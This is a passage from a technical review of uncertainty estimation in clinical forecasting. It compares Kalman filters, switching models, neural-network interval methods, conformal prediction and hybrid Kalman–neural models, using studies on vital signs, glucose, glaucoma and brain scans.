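| Explanation | Probability before the reading | Probability after a reading of 50 | Estimated true pressure (mmHg) |
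|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation | 98% | 8% | 56.8 |
| Kinked line | 1% | 44% | 71.5 |
| Bleeding | 1% | 48% | 50.5 |

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 10.8 mmHg, compared with 2.5 mmHg for the ordinary filter. The surprising reading rightly widened the range. A doctor would also want to see the separate explanations, because the combined mean of 60 mmHg is unlikely under either of the two main ones.

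Smith and West (1983), in *Monitoring Renal Transplants*, used this approach to look for signs that patients were rejecting a new kidney. They tracked the reciprocal of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Their model compared four explanations for each new value: no change, a jump in level, a change in slope and a faulty measurement. The warning was based on the probability of a change, which depended on the filter's variances. A point forecast could show that a reading was low, but not whether it was unusually low for that patient.

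In *Factorial Switching Linear Dynamical Systems applied to Physiological Condition Monitoring*, Quinn, Williams and McIntosh extended the idea to premature babies, whose monitors record heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood gases every second. Their model has several switches that can be on at the same time. Some represent artefacts, such as a disconnected probe, and others represent changes in the baby, such as *bradycardia*, a slowing of the heart.

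The model keeps separate estimates of the baby's true condition and of the artefact. When a temperature probe falls off, its reading drifts towards the air temperature at a rate that depends on the probe. A baby who is getting colder would not be expected to follow the same curve. When staff take a blood sample, a saline pump makes the blood-pressure reading rise steadily. When a probe reads zero, the model sets the matching entry of $H$ to zero, so the filter treats the reading as missing.

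Experts had labelled the settings in the training data, which simplified fitting to estimating an ordinary Kalman filter for each setting. Quinn and colleagues also did not need an example of every combination of events. For example, a disconnected heart-rate probe reads zero whatever the heart is doing, so they could learn the effects of disconnection and bradycardia separately and let disconnection take priority.

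No list of events will be complete, so Quinn and colleagues added an "X-factor" for anything abnormal that the other switches don't explain. It uses the normal model with $Q$ multiplied by 1.2. This widens the distribution, so readings far from the normal pattern are more probable under the X-factor than under the normal model. Staff can therefore treat a high X-factor probability as a warning that something unusual is happening that the other switches don't explain.

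The exact calculation soon becomes impractical because it needs one Gaussian for every possible sequence of settings. With three settings, that means 59,049 Gaussians after ten readings. At each step, Quinn and colleagues merge these into one Gaussian per setting, with the same mean and variance as the Gaussians it replaces. As an alternative, they use a particle filter, which samples the settings and runs a Kalman filter for each sample.

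Their data covered 24 hours for each of 15 babies in Edinburgh, and two clinical experts marked the events, according to *Discriminative Switching Linear Dynamical Systems applied to Physiological Condition Monitoring* (2015), which reused the records. Comparing the model's output with the experts' marks tests whether the model recognises events, but not whether its ranges for future readings have the right coverage. In *A Hierarchical Switching Linear Dynamical System Applied to the Detection of Sepsis*, Stanculescu, Williams and Freer developed a later version to detect sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. Testing how well it detects sepsis doesn't test the coverage of its ranges either.

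### Whether decisions used the variance

Glaucoma slowly damages the optic nerve, and doctors track it with noisy eye-pressure and visual-field tests. In *Using Filtered Forecasting Techniques to Determine Personalized Monitoring Schedules*, Schell, Lavieri and colleagues (2014) used a Kalman filter to decide when each patient should have the next test. They fitted and tested it on records from 571 participants in two earlier glaucoma trials. The filter forecast each patient's condition and the likely error of that forecast, and a logistic regression turned the forecast into a probability that the disease had progressed.

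The date of the next test depended on the forecast's variance as well as its mean, so a patient with a reassuring mean could still need an early test if the forecast was uncertain. Compared with yearly testing, the method detected progression 57% sooner and was 29% more efficient at finding it. Patients whose disease progressed had 1.3 tests a year, and the others had 1.0. These results come from replaying old records, so no patient's appointments changed.

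The strongest clinical evidence for a Kalman-based decision comes from a system that used only the filter's point forecast. *A Randomized Trial of a Home System to Reduce Nocturnal Hypoglycemia* (Maahs, Calhoun and colleagues, 2014) studied 45 people aged 15 to 45 with type 1 diabetes, each with an insulin pump and a continuous glucose sensor. Each person used the equipment for 42 nights, and the system was randomly turned on or off each night. When on, it stopped the pump if the filter predicted that glucose would fall below 80 mg/dL (4.4 mmol/L) within 30 minutes.

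Glucose fell to 60 mg/dL or below on 21% of nights with the system on and 33% with it off. Episodes lasting more than two hours fell by 74%. But morning glucose was above 180 mg/dL after 27% of nights with the system on and 21% with it off.

The 80 mg/dL threshold is a fixed safety margin of 20 mg/dL above the level that the investigators counted as low. With readings every few minutes, a simple filter's standard deviation would be nearly constant, so basing the margin on it might have changed little unless the filter adapted to nights when glucose was unusually unstable. The trial compared the system only with having no automatic suspension, so it can't show whether suspending the pump based on the probability of low glucose would have prevented more lows or stopped the pump less often.

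## How can a neural network that predicts one number be made to give a range?

A Kalman filter calculates a variance even when nobody uses it, as in the insulin-pump trial, but a point-estimate network outputs only the forecast. Its builder has to add a method for producing a range, and five methods are common.

| Addition | Uncertainty it captures | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian output with learned variance | Aleatoric | One more output |
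| Quantile outputs | Aleatoric | One output per quantile |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Epistemic, roughly | Many runs of the network for each forecast |
| Deep ensemble | Epistemic, and aleatoric if each network has a variance output | Training and running several networks |
| Split conformal prediction | Total error, without separating the two kinds | Patients held back from training |

### From a patient's history to a point forecast

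A *recurrent network* reads the history one step at a time and keeps a running summary $h_t$, which is a list of numbers. Engineers call it a hidden state, but unlike the state in a physiological model it has no agreed meaning. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type, the update is

$$h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

Here $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate summary calculated from the new reading and the old summary, $z_t$ is a set of gates between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The gates do a similar job to the Kalman gain, but they depend on the value of the reading, so a sudden reading of 50 mmHg can change the summary differently from an ordinary 66. Some networks put a Kalman update inside this loop. A final layer turns the last summary into the forecast, $\hat y = w^\top h_T + b$.

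GRU-D is a version for records with gaps. When a reading is missing, it moves the last value $x_{\text{last}}$ towards the training average $\bar x$:

$$\hat x = \gamma\, x_{\text{last}} + (1-\gamma)\,\bar x$$

The weight $\gamma$ starts at 1 and shrinks as the time since the last reading grows, at a rate the network learns. If the last pressure was 66, the average is 75, and $\gamma$ has fallen to 0.5, the network uses 70.5.

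A *Transformer* has no running summary. It compares the latest step with every earlier one and takes a weighted average:

$$\text{summary} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

The vectors $q$, $k_i$ and $v_i$, each of length $d$, are learned functions of the readings. An earlier reading gets a large weight $a_i$ if its $k_i$ points in a similar direction to the latest step's $q$. The network stacks several of these layers, and the last one feeds the same kind of final layer as in the GRU.

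Training fits one set of weights to all patients together, so the forecasts reflect an individual patient only through that patient's history. Hinrichs and colleagues suggest that this works in intensive care because some dynamics, correlations and limits of human physiology apply to everyone, and because staff follow strict treatment guidelines, which make the curves more alike. A single network can also forecast several vital signs at once, as in He and Chiang's *Simultaneous forecasting of vital sign trajectories in the ICU* (2025). Most earlier work had trained a separate model for each vital sign.

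### A second output for the variance

The simplest way to get a range is to add a second output for the standard deviation $\sigma$ and train the network on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood instead of the squared error. The training data doesn't need to include correct values of $\sigma$. Among patients with similar histories, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared error of their predictions, so the network learns to predict wider distributions for histories that tend to precede large errors.

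The loss can also leave the network with a poor mean and a large variance for difficult patients. Its slope with respect to the mean is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$, so training corrects the mean less when the variance is large. An error of 10 mmHg has a sixteenth as much influence when $\sigma$ is 20 as when it is 5.

In *Renaissance of RNNs in Streaming Clinical Time Series*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025) added this output to a GRU-D and a small Transformer. Both networks read 60 seconds of heart rate and forecast the next second. The data came from the MIT–BIH Arrhythmia Database, with separate recordings for training and testing. The data had no gaps, so GRU-D worked as an ordinary GRU. The errors below are in beats per minute, averaged over three training runs.

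| | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | CRPS | CRPS ÷ absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU-D | 12.6 | 21.5 | 10.1 | 0.80 |
| Transformer | 11.3 | 18.4 | 8.4 | 0.75 |
| Repeating the last value | 14.5 | 27.1 | 13.2 | 0.92 |

These are large errors for a forecast one second ahead, probably because each heart rate comes from a single gap between beats. If a beat arrives after 0.5 seconds instead of 0.8, the rate jumps from 75 to 120 beats per minute.

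The Transformer had the lowest CRPS, but much of the improvement comes from better point forecasts. Tong and colleagues take the low scores as a sign of well-shaped distributions. The ratio in the last column, calculated here from their results, is a rough check on this. If every Gaussian forecast were correct, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, whatever the mix of widths. In the earlier blood-pressure example, it is 0.76 when the forecaster's standard deviation is half the correct value and 0.82 when it is double. Both networks' distributions therefore seem to have been noticeably wrong in width or shape. The ratio can't be used to tell whether they were too narrow or too wide, and Tong and colleagues did not report coverage.

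They did try to repair the calibration of a second output, the probability that heart rate would average at least 100 over the next ten seconds. *Temperature scaling* divides the network's raw score $s$ by a constant $T$, fitted on validation data, before converting it to a probability:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s/T}}$$

This consistently improved calibration, but predicted and observed risk still differed by an average of 0.27 for GRU-D and 0.30 for the Transformer. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.179 and 0.210, respectively. Predicting a 14.6% risk for every window, which is the share of windows that had the event, would have scored 0.124.

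The training loss probably explains why the repair fell short. Tong and colleagues weighted the rare positive windows by $\alpha$, the ratio of negatives to positives, which adds $\log\alpha$ to the score that minimises the loss. The ratio was about 8.5 across their whole dataset. With that weight, a window with a true risk of 11% gets a predicted risk of 50%. Its raw score is zero, so dividing by $T$ leaves the prediction at 50%. Subtracting $\log\alpha$ from the score would have been more suitable.

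### Quantile outputs

A network can also forecast quantiles directly, without assuming a Gaussian shape. For quantile $q$ and forecast $a$, it trains on the *pinball loss*:

$$\rho_q(y,a) = \begin{cases} q\,(y-a) & \text{if } y \ge a\\ (1-q)\,(a-y) & \text{if } y < a\end{cases}$$

At $q=0.9$, the loss is 9 for a reading 10 mmHg above the forecast and 1 for a reading 10 mmHg below it. These are the unequal penalties of the insulin-dosing rule, so the average loss is lowest at the 90th percentile. For a 90% interval, the network needs outputs at $q=0.05$ and $q=0.95$. The loss doesn't prevent the lower output from exceeding the upper one, so *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) sorts the two after each forecast.

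The pinball loss also works with other kinds of model. Zhao (2026), in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, used it to train decision trees on blood pressure during surgery. The trees predict the 90th percentile of the depth of any fall below 65 mmHg, added up over the next 15 minutes. Zhao tested them on 506 patients who were not in the training data.

| Forecast | Outcomes at or below the 90th percentile | Pinball loss (mmHg·min) |
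|---|---|---|
| Trees using 30 minutes of pressure history | 91.2% | 2.20 |
| Trees using the latest pressure only | 90.9% | 2.54 |
| Current shortfall carried forward, with a fixed correction | 90.7% | 2.90 |

Coverage was almost the same for all three methods, but using the full history cut the loss by 24% compared with the simplest method. Pressure stayed above 65 in about two-thirds of the test windows, so the upper limit could not be too low in those. All the misses were in the remaining third of windows, where the limit was too low more than a quarter of the time. Even a perfect 90th percentile would have a similar miss rate in that third, because nobody knows in advance which windows will contain a fall.

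Neural networks trained this way have no guarantee of coverage, and Wang and colleagues (2025), in a study of vital signs, add that these networks tend to do badly on unfamiliar data. In *OmniTFT*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a quantile network on 13,277 intensive-care admissions and tested it in two further cohorts of 4,188 and 23,238. For each of eight quantities, the network forecast a band from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Coverage was close to the stated level for several quantities, but less so for high temperatures and for low values of the *SF ratio*, which is blood oxygen saturation divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. Xu and colleagues warn against treating the bands as uniformly calibrated.

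Their sampling method may be partly responsible. To stop stable periods from dominating training, they chose windows so that about half had large changes *during the forecast period*. The network therefore learned quantiles for patients more volatile than those in the test data, which would tend to make the bands too wide. The weighted loss in the heart-rate study has the same kind of problem.

### Dropout and ensembles

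Gaussian and quantile outputs come from one fitted network, so they leave out epistemic uncertainty.

*Dropout* is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Normally, all the units are on when the network makes a forecast, but *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps switching them off at random and runs the network many times on the same history. The mean of the results is the forecast, and their standard deviation measures its uncertainty.

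If each dropout run gives only a point forecast, the spread across runs leaves out the noise in the outcome. Suppose a network's errors have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg and its forecasts across dropout runs have a standard deviation of 4 mmHg. A 95% interval based on the dropout spread would extend 7.8 mmHg either side of the forecast and cover only 57% of readings.

Intervals on real data have been similarly poor. In *An Uncertainty Estimation Model for Health Signal Prediction*, Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2023) forecast six vital signs one to three minutes ahead by running a network ten times with 20% of its units switched off. The 95% intervals covered between 53% and 70% of readings. With the full training data, the mean squared error was almost 50% higher for three-minute forecasts than for one-minute forecasts, but the intervals were slightly narrower.

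Tan and McBeth (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, studied 25 people with type 1 diabetes and also found dropout intervals too narrow. They compared dropout with *evidential* outputs, where the network gives four parameters that define a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The distribution's variance includes both aleatoric and epistemic parts, and the network needs to run only once per forecast. For the Transformer's 30-minute forecasts, stated and actual coverage differed by an average of 9 percentage points with dropout and 3 with evidential outputs. The evidential uncertainty was also much better at identifying forecasts with large errors. Its correlation with error was 0.68, compared with 0.23 for dropout.

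This is good evidence against using dropout alone, but weaker evidence for evidential outputs in particular. Tan and McBeth trained the dropout networks on squared error, with no output for noise, and adding a variance output might have removed much of the difference. They also tested on later data from the same 25 people, so the results don't show how reliable the ranges would be for a new patient.

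A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. If network $m$ of $M$ gives a mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$, the combined mean $\bar\mu$ is their average and the combined variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

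This is the variance split given earlier, except that it averages over the networks instead of over all plausible parameters. If the networks gave only point forecasts, the first part would be missing, as it is with plain dropout.

Wang and colleagues (2023) note that ensembles usually give more reliable uncertainty estimates than dropout. A suggested reason is that the dropout forecasts all come from one set of weights and are too alike. Ensemble members can also be too alike, because they have the same design and usually the same training data. If the hospital that supplied the data rarely treated a certain condition, all the networks may make the same mistake. The estimated epistemic uncertainty would then be small even though the forecast was badly wrong.

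### Intervals from held-out errors

*Split conformal prediction*, which sets interval widths from held-out errors, works with any forecaster. For a 90% interval from 99 held-out forecasts of blood pressure, the steps are:

1. Calculate the absolute error of each forecast.
2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 14 mmHg.
4. Put 14 mmHg either side of each new forecast. A forecast of 72 gets an interval of 58 to 86.

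The reasoning needs no bell curve. Rank the 99 errors together with the error of the new forecast. If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, and in that case it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99. In general, for $n$ errors and a miss rate of $\alpha$, Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, gives the rank as

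$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors, a 99% interval uses the largest error, and a 99.5% interval would have to be infinitely wide.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 errors that a researcher might have collected. For any one set, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. The 90% is also an average over patients. Sabashvili calls this *marginal* coverage and distinguishes it from *conditional* coverage, which would hold for each kind of patient. No method can generally guarantee conditional coverage without further assumptions.

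A fixed margin covers unstable patients too rarely, but conformal prediction can also correct margins that vary between forecasts. One version divides each held-out error by the standard deviation the network gave for that forecast. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2.1, each margin is 2.1 times the forecast's standard deviation, which gives 10.5 mmHg for a standard deviation of 5 mmHg and 21 mmHg for one of 10 mmHg. Correct Gaussian forecasts would give a ratio close to 1.64, so 2.1 also suggests that the network's standard deviations are too small.

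Another version starts from a quantile network with limits $l_i$ and $u_i$, and measures how far each reading falls outside them:

$$s_i = \max(l_i - y_i,\; y_i - u_i)$$

The score is negative when the reading is between the limits. Both limits then move outwards by the 90th smallest score, or inwards if that score is negative. *Generative Quantile Bayesian Prediction* (2025) calls the two parts of this method complementary, since the quantile network adapts the width of the range to each patient and the conformal step corrects the overall coverage.

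### Many readings, few patients

The ranking argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the errors would not change the probability of the whole set. Errors from 100 patients drawn at random from one population, with one forecast each, are exchangeable. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) points out that pooled repeated readings from the same patients are not exchangeable with a reading from a new patient.

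Suppose the 99 errors come from three patients with 33 readings each. In the most extreme case, each patient has the same absolute error every time, say 5, 8 and 14 mmHg. The 90th smallest error is then 14, the largest of the three. A fourth patient from the same population has a one in four chance of having a larger error than all of them, so the interval labelled 90% has only 75% coverage for new patients. Real errors vary within a patient, so the shortfall is usually smaller, but adding more readings from the same three patients doesn't remove it.

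One solution is to pick a single reading at random from each of 99 patients. The network's errors on those readings are exchangeable with its error on a random reading from a new patient, but this leaves most of the data unused. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) gives a method that provides the same guarantee while using every reading. It assumes that patients are exchangeable with one another and that the readings within each patient are too. The second assumption is doubtful for vital signs, because the order of the readings matters when a patient is getting worse.

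Treating each patient as a single unit avoids that assumption. Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, give patient $i$ one score, the largest error at any visit, relative to the forecast's standard deviation:

$$R_i = \max_t \frac{|y_{i,t}-\hat y_{i,t}|}{\sigma_{i,t}}$$

They then take the patient score at the usual rank and multiply every standard deviation by it. This guarantees that, for at least 90% of new patients, *every* reading will fall inside the band. Ordinary intervals aim to contain only 90% of readings, so these bands have to be wider. With six independent Gaussian errors per patient and correct standard deviations, the multiplier would be about 2.4 instead of 1.64.

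Tassopoulou and colleagues compared several of these additions on the same people, which makes their study the most useful recent clinical test. They forecast two brain measurements linked to Alzheimer's disease, the volumes of the hippocampus and of the fluid-filled ventricles, with data on 2,200 people for each. The models used the first visit to forecast later scans. Over ten random splits of the data, the quantile network, the dropout network and an ensemble trained on resampled data all fell short of the intended coverage. Two models that combined neural networks with Gaussian statistics exceeded it by a clear margin. After conformal calibration that treated each person as one unit, all five reached the target with fairly narrow bands. These results may not carry over to intensive care, where patients can change within minutes, because brain volumes change over years.

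Tassopoulou and colleagues also calibrated separately within groups defined by sex, race, diagnosis, education or a genetic risk factor, so that the guarantee holds within each group. Under the rank formula, each group then needs at least nine patients for a 90% band and 19 for a 95% band. At those minimums, the width depends entirely on the patient with the largest score.

*Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) forecast the size of lesions on CT scans with just enough calibration patients for a 95% band, so it had to use the largest score. The deep ensemble's intervals covered 99.7% of outcomes before calibration and all of them afterwards. They were far too wide for 95% intervals, but a more precise correction would need more calibration patients.

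Calibrating by patient also assumes that future patients come from the same population as the calibration patients. This assumption may not hold at another hospital or after a change in treatment, so some methods keep adjusting the width of the range after deployment, using the errors in new predictions.

### Vital-sign intervals based on reconstruction

Wang and colleagues (2025) base the width of the interval on how unfamiliar a patient's recent readings are. They first train an ordinary point-estimate network, then train a second network to reconstruct the original readings from the first network's internal features. The second network learns to do this for typical patients, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the patient is unlike those in the training data. The method needs only one run and leaves the forecasting network unchanged.

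Wang and colleagues turn the reconstruction errors into 95% intervals in two ways. The *nearest-neighbour* method finds validation cases with similar reconstruction errors and applies the conformal rule to their forecast errors alone. The *Gaussian copula* method converts all the errors to ranks, maps the ranks onto a bell curve, fits a joint Gaussian distribution, and takes the 95th percentile of the forecast error given the reconstruction errors. Both methods keep a separate reconstruction error for each input, so an unusual heart rate isn't averaged away when the other readings are normal.

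They used two public intensive-care datasets.

| | MIMIC | PhysioNet 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 57, after selection from 121 | 2,485 |
| Variables | Three blood pressures, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation | Three blood pressures, heart rate, urine output |
| History used | 5 minutes | 5 hours |
| Forecasts | 1, 2 and 3 minutes ahead | 1, 2 and 3 hours ahead |
| Training, validation and test cases | 38,769; 8,765; 12,032 | 11,608; 1,244; 12,253 |

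The comparison methods all scaled conformal intervals by a measure of uncertainty. The measures came from a single combined reconstruction error, Monte Carlo dropout, random noise added inside the network, a Bayesian neural network (whose weights are probability distributions), evidential outputs, and a Gaussian process.

On the minute-level data, the two new methods had the best coverage, with slightly wider intervals. On the hourly data, the copula method had both the best coverage and the narrowest intervals, while the nearest-neighbour method did worse, probably because it had few validation cases. Reconstruction error was also the best guide to the size of the forecast error, though not a strong one. On the minute-level data, their correlation was 0.43 at one minute and 0.37 at three, compared with 0.19 and 0.12 for dropout.

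The 2025 paper shows coverage and width only as colours on a relative scale, so readers can see how the methods rank but not how close any of them came to 95%. The group's 2023 manuscript gives figures for earlier versions of the two methods on the same 57 patients. Its Gaussian version did not yet include the conversion to ranks, and its dropout intervals had no conformal correction. Each range covers the three forecast times.

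| Method (95% intervals) | Coverage | Average width, as a share of the variable's range |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, nearest neighbours | 89–90% | 7–9% |
| Reconstruction, Gaussian | 95–96% | 12–15% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 53–69% | 3–4% |
| Gaussian process, trained on ten patients | 98% | 38–39% |

The Gaussian version came closest to its stated coverage. But Wang and colleagues split the 57 patients at random, with 10% for validation and 20% for testing, so the 8,765 validation cases came from about six people and the 12,032 test cases from about 11. With so few patients, 95% coverage in the test data is only weak evidence that the intervals would have similar coverage in new patients. The hourly dataset is much stronger in this respect, but the paper does not report its absolute coverage.

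The overall score in the 2025 study also gives coverage much more weight than width. It adds the average width, as a fraction of the variable's range, to 1,000 times the squared difference between actual and target coverage. Coverage of 89% adds about 3.7 to the score, whereas doubling the width from 9% to 18% of the range adds only 0.09. The score therefore ranks methods mostly by coverage, and a proper score such as the CRPS or the pinball loss would have balanced coverage and width better. The comparison also did not include a deep ensemble or a quantile network, although the few earlier studies Wang and colleagues found that gave intervals for vital signs had used quantile regression.

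## What do models that combine Kalman filters and neural networks offer?

A Kalman filter calculates the variance of its forecasts, but the modeler has to supply its equations. Models that combine the filter with a neural network keep some of the filter's steps and learn the rest from data. They differ in which part they learn and in how they produce a range around the forecast, which a point-estimate neural network can't provide without an added method.

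| Model | What it learns | How it updates the hidden state | Source of the forecast's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Kalman filter | The transition and measurement functions | Approximately, by variational inference | Random hidden states and learned measurement noise |
| Latent stochastic differential equation (SDE) | The direction and randomness of continuous change | Approximately, by variational inference | Simulated random paths and learned noise |
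| Recurrent Kalman network; continuous recurrent unit (CRU) | An encoder, a decoder and linear dynamics between them | Kalman equations in a learned space | A separate decoder output |
| GRU-ODE-Bayes | The dynamics and the update | A network that imitates Bayes' rule | Network outputs for the mean and variance |
| KalmanNet | The gain | The usual correction, with the learned gain | The gain, under certain conditions |
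| HealthArc | The dynamics and the correction | A learned correction based on the forecast's error | None in its evaluated forecasts of measurements |

### Learned equations, approximate updates

Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag introduced *deep Kalman filters* in 2015. The layout is that of a state-space model, but networks replace the matrices $F$ and $H$. For Gaussian readings, the model is

$$z_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f(z_{t-1},u_t),\,Q(z_{t-1},u_t)\big), \qquad y_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(g(z_t),\,R(z_t)\big).$$

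The process noise can now depend on the hidden state $z$, so the model can learn that some patients change more unpredictably than others. Because the functions are nonlinear, deep Kalman filters replace the exact update with *variational inference*, in which another network $q$ reads the patient's record and outputs an approximate distribution for the hidden state. Training raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

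$$\log p(y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y\mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid y)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards hidden states that reproduce the readings. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and penalises states that the model's dynamics make improbable. The bound is lower than the true log-likelihood by the KL divergence between $q$ and the correct distribution of the state, which is usually impossible to calculate.

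Approximations of this kind tend to be too narrow. If two hidden variables have a correlation of 0.9 given the readings, the best Gaussian approximation that treats them as independent gives each a standard deviation only 44% of the correct value. *GRU-ODE-Bayes* (De Brouwer, Arany and colleagues, 2019) describes deep Kalman filters as useful for reconstructing past states and estimating what another treatment would have done, but less suited to forecasting.

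A *latent SDE* applies the same idea in continuous time, which suits irregular readings. Its hidden state follows

$$dx = \mu(x,u)\,dt + \sigma(x,u)\,dW,$$

where $u$ stands for treatments, $W$ is continuous random noise, and networks supply the drift $\mu$ and the diffusion $\sigma$. Over a short time $\delta$, the state moves by about $\mu\delta$ plus a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$. If pressure is drifting down by 1 mmHg per hour with a diffusion of 2, then in the next quarter of an hour it falls by 0.25 mmHg on average, with a standard deviation of 1 mmHg. Repeating such steps produces one possible future, and many repetitions produce a predictive distribution.

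Training uses a second equation with the same diffusion $\sigma$ but a drift $\nu$ that depends on the patient's readings. The penalty for departing from the model's own drift $\mu$ accumulates at a rate of $\tfrac12\|(\nu-\mu)/\sigma\|^2$. A larger diffusion reduces this penalty but also makes simulated futures more scattered.

### The CRU, step by step

*Modeling Irregular Time Series with Continuous Recurrent Units* (Schirmer, Eltayeb and colleagues, 2022) avoids the approximate update by making the hidden dynamics linear. One network maps the readings into a space where a Kalman filter can operate, and another maps the result back. In an example with invented numbers, a single hidden variable had a mean of 0.200 and a variance of 0.100 after the last reading, two hours ago.

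1. **Encoder.** A network converts the new reading, 66 mmHg, into a "latent observation" of −0.600 and gives it a noise variance of 0.300.
2. **Propagation.** Between readings, the hidden variable follows $dz = az\,dt + d\beta$, where the noise $\beta$ adds variance at a rate $q$. After a gap of $\Delta$ hours,

$$m^- = e^{a\Delta}m, \qquad P^- = e^{2a\Delta}P + q\,\frac{e^{2a\Delta}-1}{2a}.$$

   With $a=-0.1$, $q=0.1$ and $\Delta=2$, the mean becomes 0.164 and the variance 0.232.

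3. **Gain.** The standard formula gives $0.232/(0.232+0.300)=0.436$. The mean moves to −0.169 and the variance falls to 0.131.
4. **Decoder.** One network converts the updated mean and variance into a predicted value, say 69 mmHg. Another converts them into a standard deviation, say 5 mmHg.

To forecast, the Continuous Recurrent Unit (CRU) propagates the state without updating it on new observations, then decodes the result. Training adjusts all the networks together to lower the Gaussian negative log-likelihood of the decoder's output.

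For intensive-care data, Schirmer and colleagues used 20 hidden variables and 10 latent observations. They also made the dynamics more flexible than one fixed matrix would allow. After each update, a small network uses the current mean to weight 20 learned matrices, and their weighted average determines how the state changes until the next reading.

The CRU's encoder sets the measurement noise from the readings, so the CRU can learn to give less weight to some of them. If the encoder assigned a noise variance of 3.0 to a 300 mmHg reading caused by a line flush, the gain would drop from 0.436 to 0.072. In a test with images of a swinging pendulum, the gain fell when the images were noisy. In weather data, it was lower when fewer variables were present. But the encoder uses only the current readings, so it would assign the same noise variance to a pressure of 50 mmHg whether the patient's pressure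 an hour earlier had been 52 or 80.

The *recurrent Kalman network*, which Becker and colleagues published in 2019, is the CRU's predecessor. It works in regular time steps and divides the hidden state into an observed half and a memory half. Each observed variable may correlate only with its own partner in memory. With 20 hidden variables, the model therefore tracks 30 variances and covariances instead of 210, and ordinary division replaces the matrix inversion in the gain. The CRU uses the same simplification, so its updates are exact only if the omitted correlations are zero.

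### Exact updates do not guarantee calibrated forecasts

The Kalman filter's guarantee applies when the readings follow the filter's equations. In a CRU, the encoder's outputs serve as the readings. The training loss depends only on the decoded forecast, so it doesn't measure whether these outputs follow the linear dynamics with the stated noise.

The size of the hidden variance has no fixed meaning either. In the example above, multiplying every variance by 100, including the process noise and the encoder's noise, leaves the gain at 0.436 and every mean unchanged, but raises the updated variance from 0.131 to 13.1. A decoder can learn to convert either number into a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. Schirmer and colleagues fix the starting variance at 10, but its influence fades as readings arrive.

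The range given for a blood pressure forecast therefore comes from a learned variance output, which has the same weaknesses as a variance output added to an ordinary network. The filter gives the decoder useful information, since the hidden variance grows between readings and shrinks after each one. But the decoder has to learn from data how much to widen the forecast range.

Schirmer and colleagues report likelihoods for one task, estimating a pendulum's angle from noisy images. The CRU's NLL was −5.49, and that of an ordinary GRU with a variance output and the time gaps as an extra input was −5.45. Lower is better, and the 0.04 difference could be chance because results varied by 0.05 to 0.09 between runs. Without the time gaps, the GRU's NLL was −4.78, so on this task adding the gaps as an input helped far more than building a Kalman filter into the network.

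### Recovering the variance from KalmanNet's gain

In KalmanNet, the user supplies $F$ and $H$, which may be imperfect, and a recurrent network learns the gain. The network doesn't need $Q$ or $R$ to estimate the state. It is trained to minimise squared error, so on its own it gives only a point estimate. Klein, Revach and colleagues (2021) showed how to obtain a variance for that estimate in *Uncertainty in Data-Driven Kalman Filtering for Partially Known State-Space Models*.

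With one variable measured directly, $K = P^-/(P^-+R)$, which rearranges to

$$P^- = \frac{KR}{1-K}, \qquad P^+ = (1-K)P^- = KR.$$

In the earlier blood-pressure example, the gain was 0.690 and $R$ was 9. The formulas return a predicted variance of 20 and an updated variance of 6.2, the same as the full filter. For several variables, the gain formula leads to

$$HP^-H^\top = (I-HK)^{-1}HKR.$$

The user can recover $P^-$ itself only if $H$ has *full column rank*, which means that, without noise, two different hidden states could never give the same readings. This requires at least as many measured quantities as hidden variables. The user must also know $R$, and the learned gain must be close to the optimal one.

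Many physiological models fail the rank condition. Suppose the hidden state contains glucose and insulin, and staff measure only glucose. The two entries of the gain are then

$$K_1 = \frac{P_{11}}{P_{11}+R}, \qquad K_2 = \frac{P_{12}}{P_{11}+R}.$$

They reveal the variance of glucose and its covariance with insulin, but not the variance of insulin, $P_{22}$. Forecasting glucose requires $P_{22}$ because current uncertainty about insulin becomes uncertainty about glucose an hour later.

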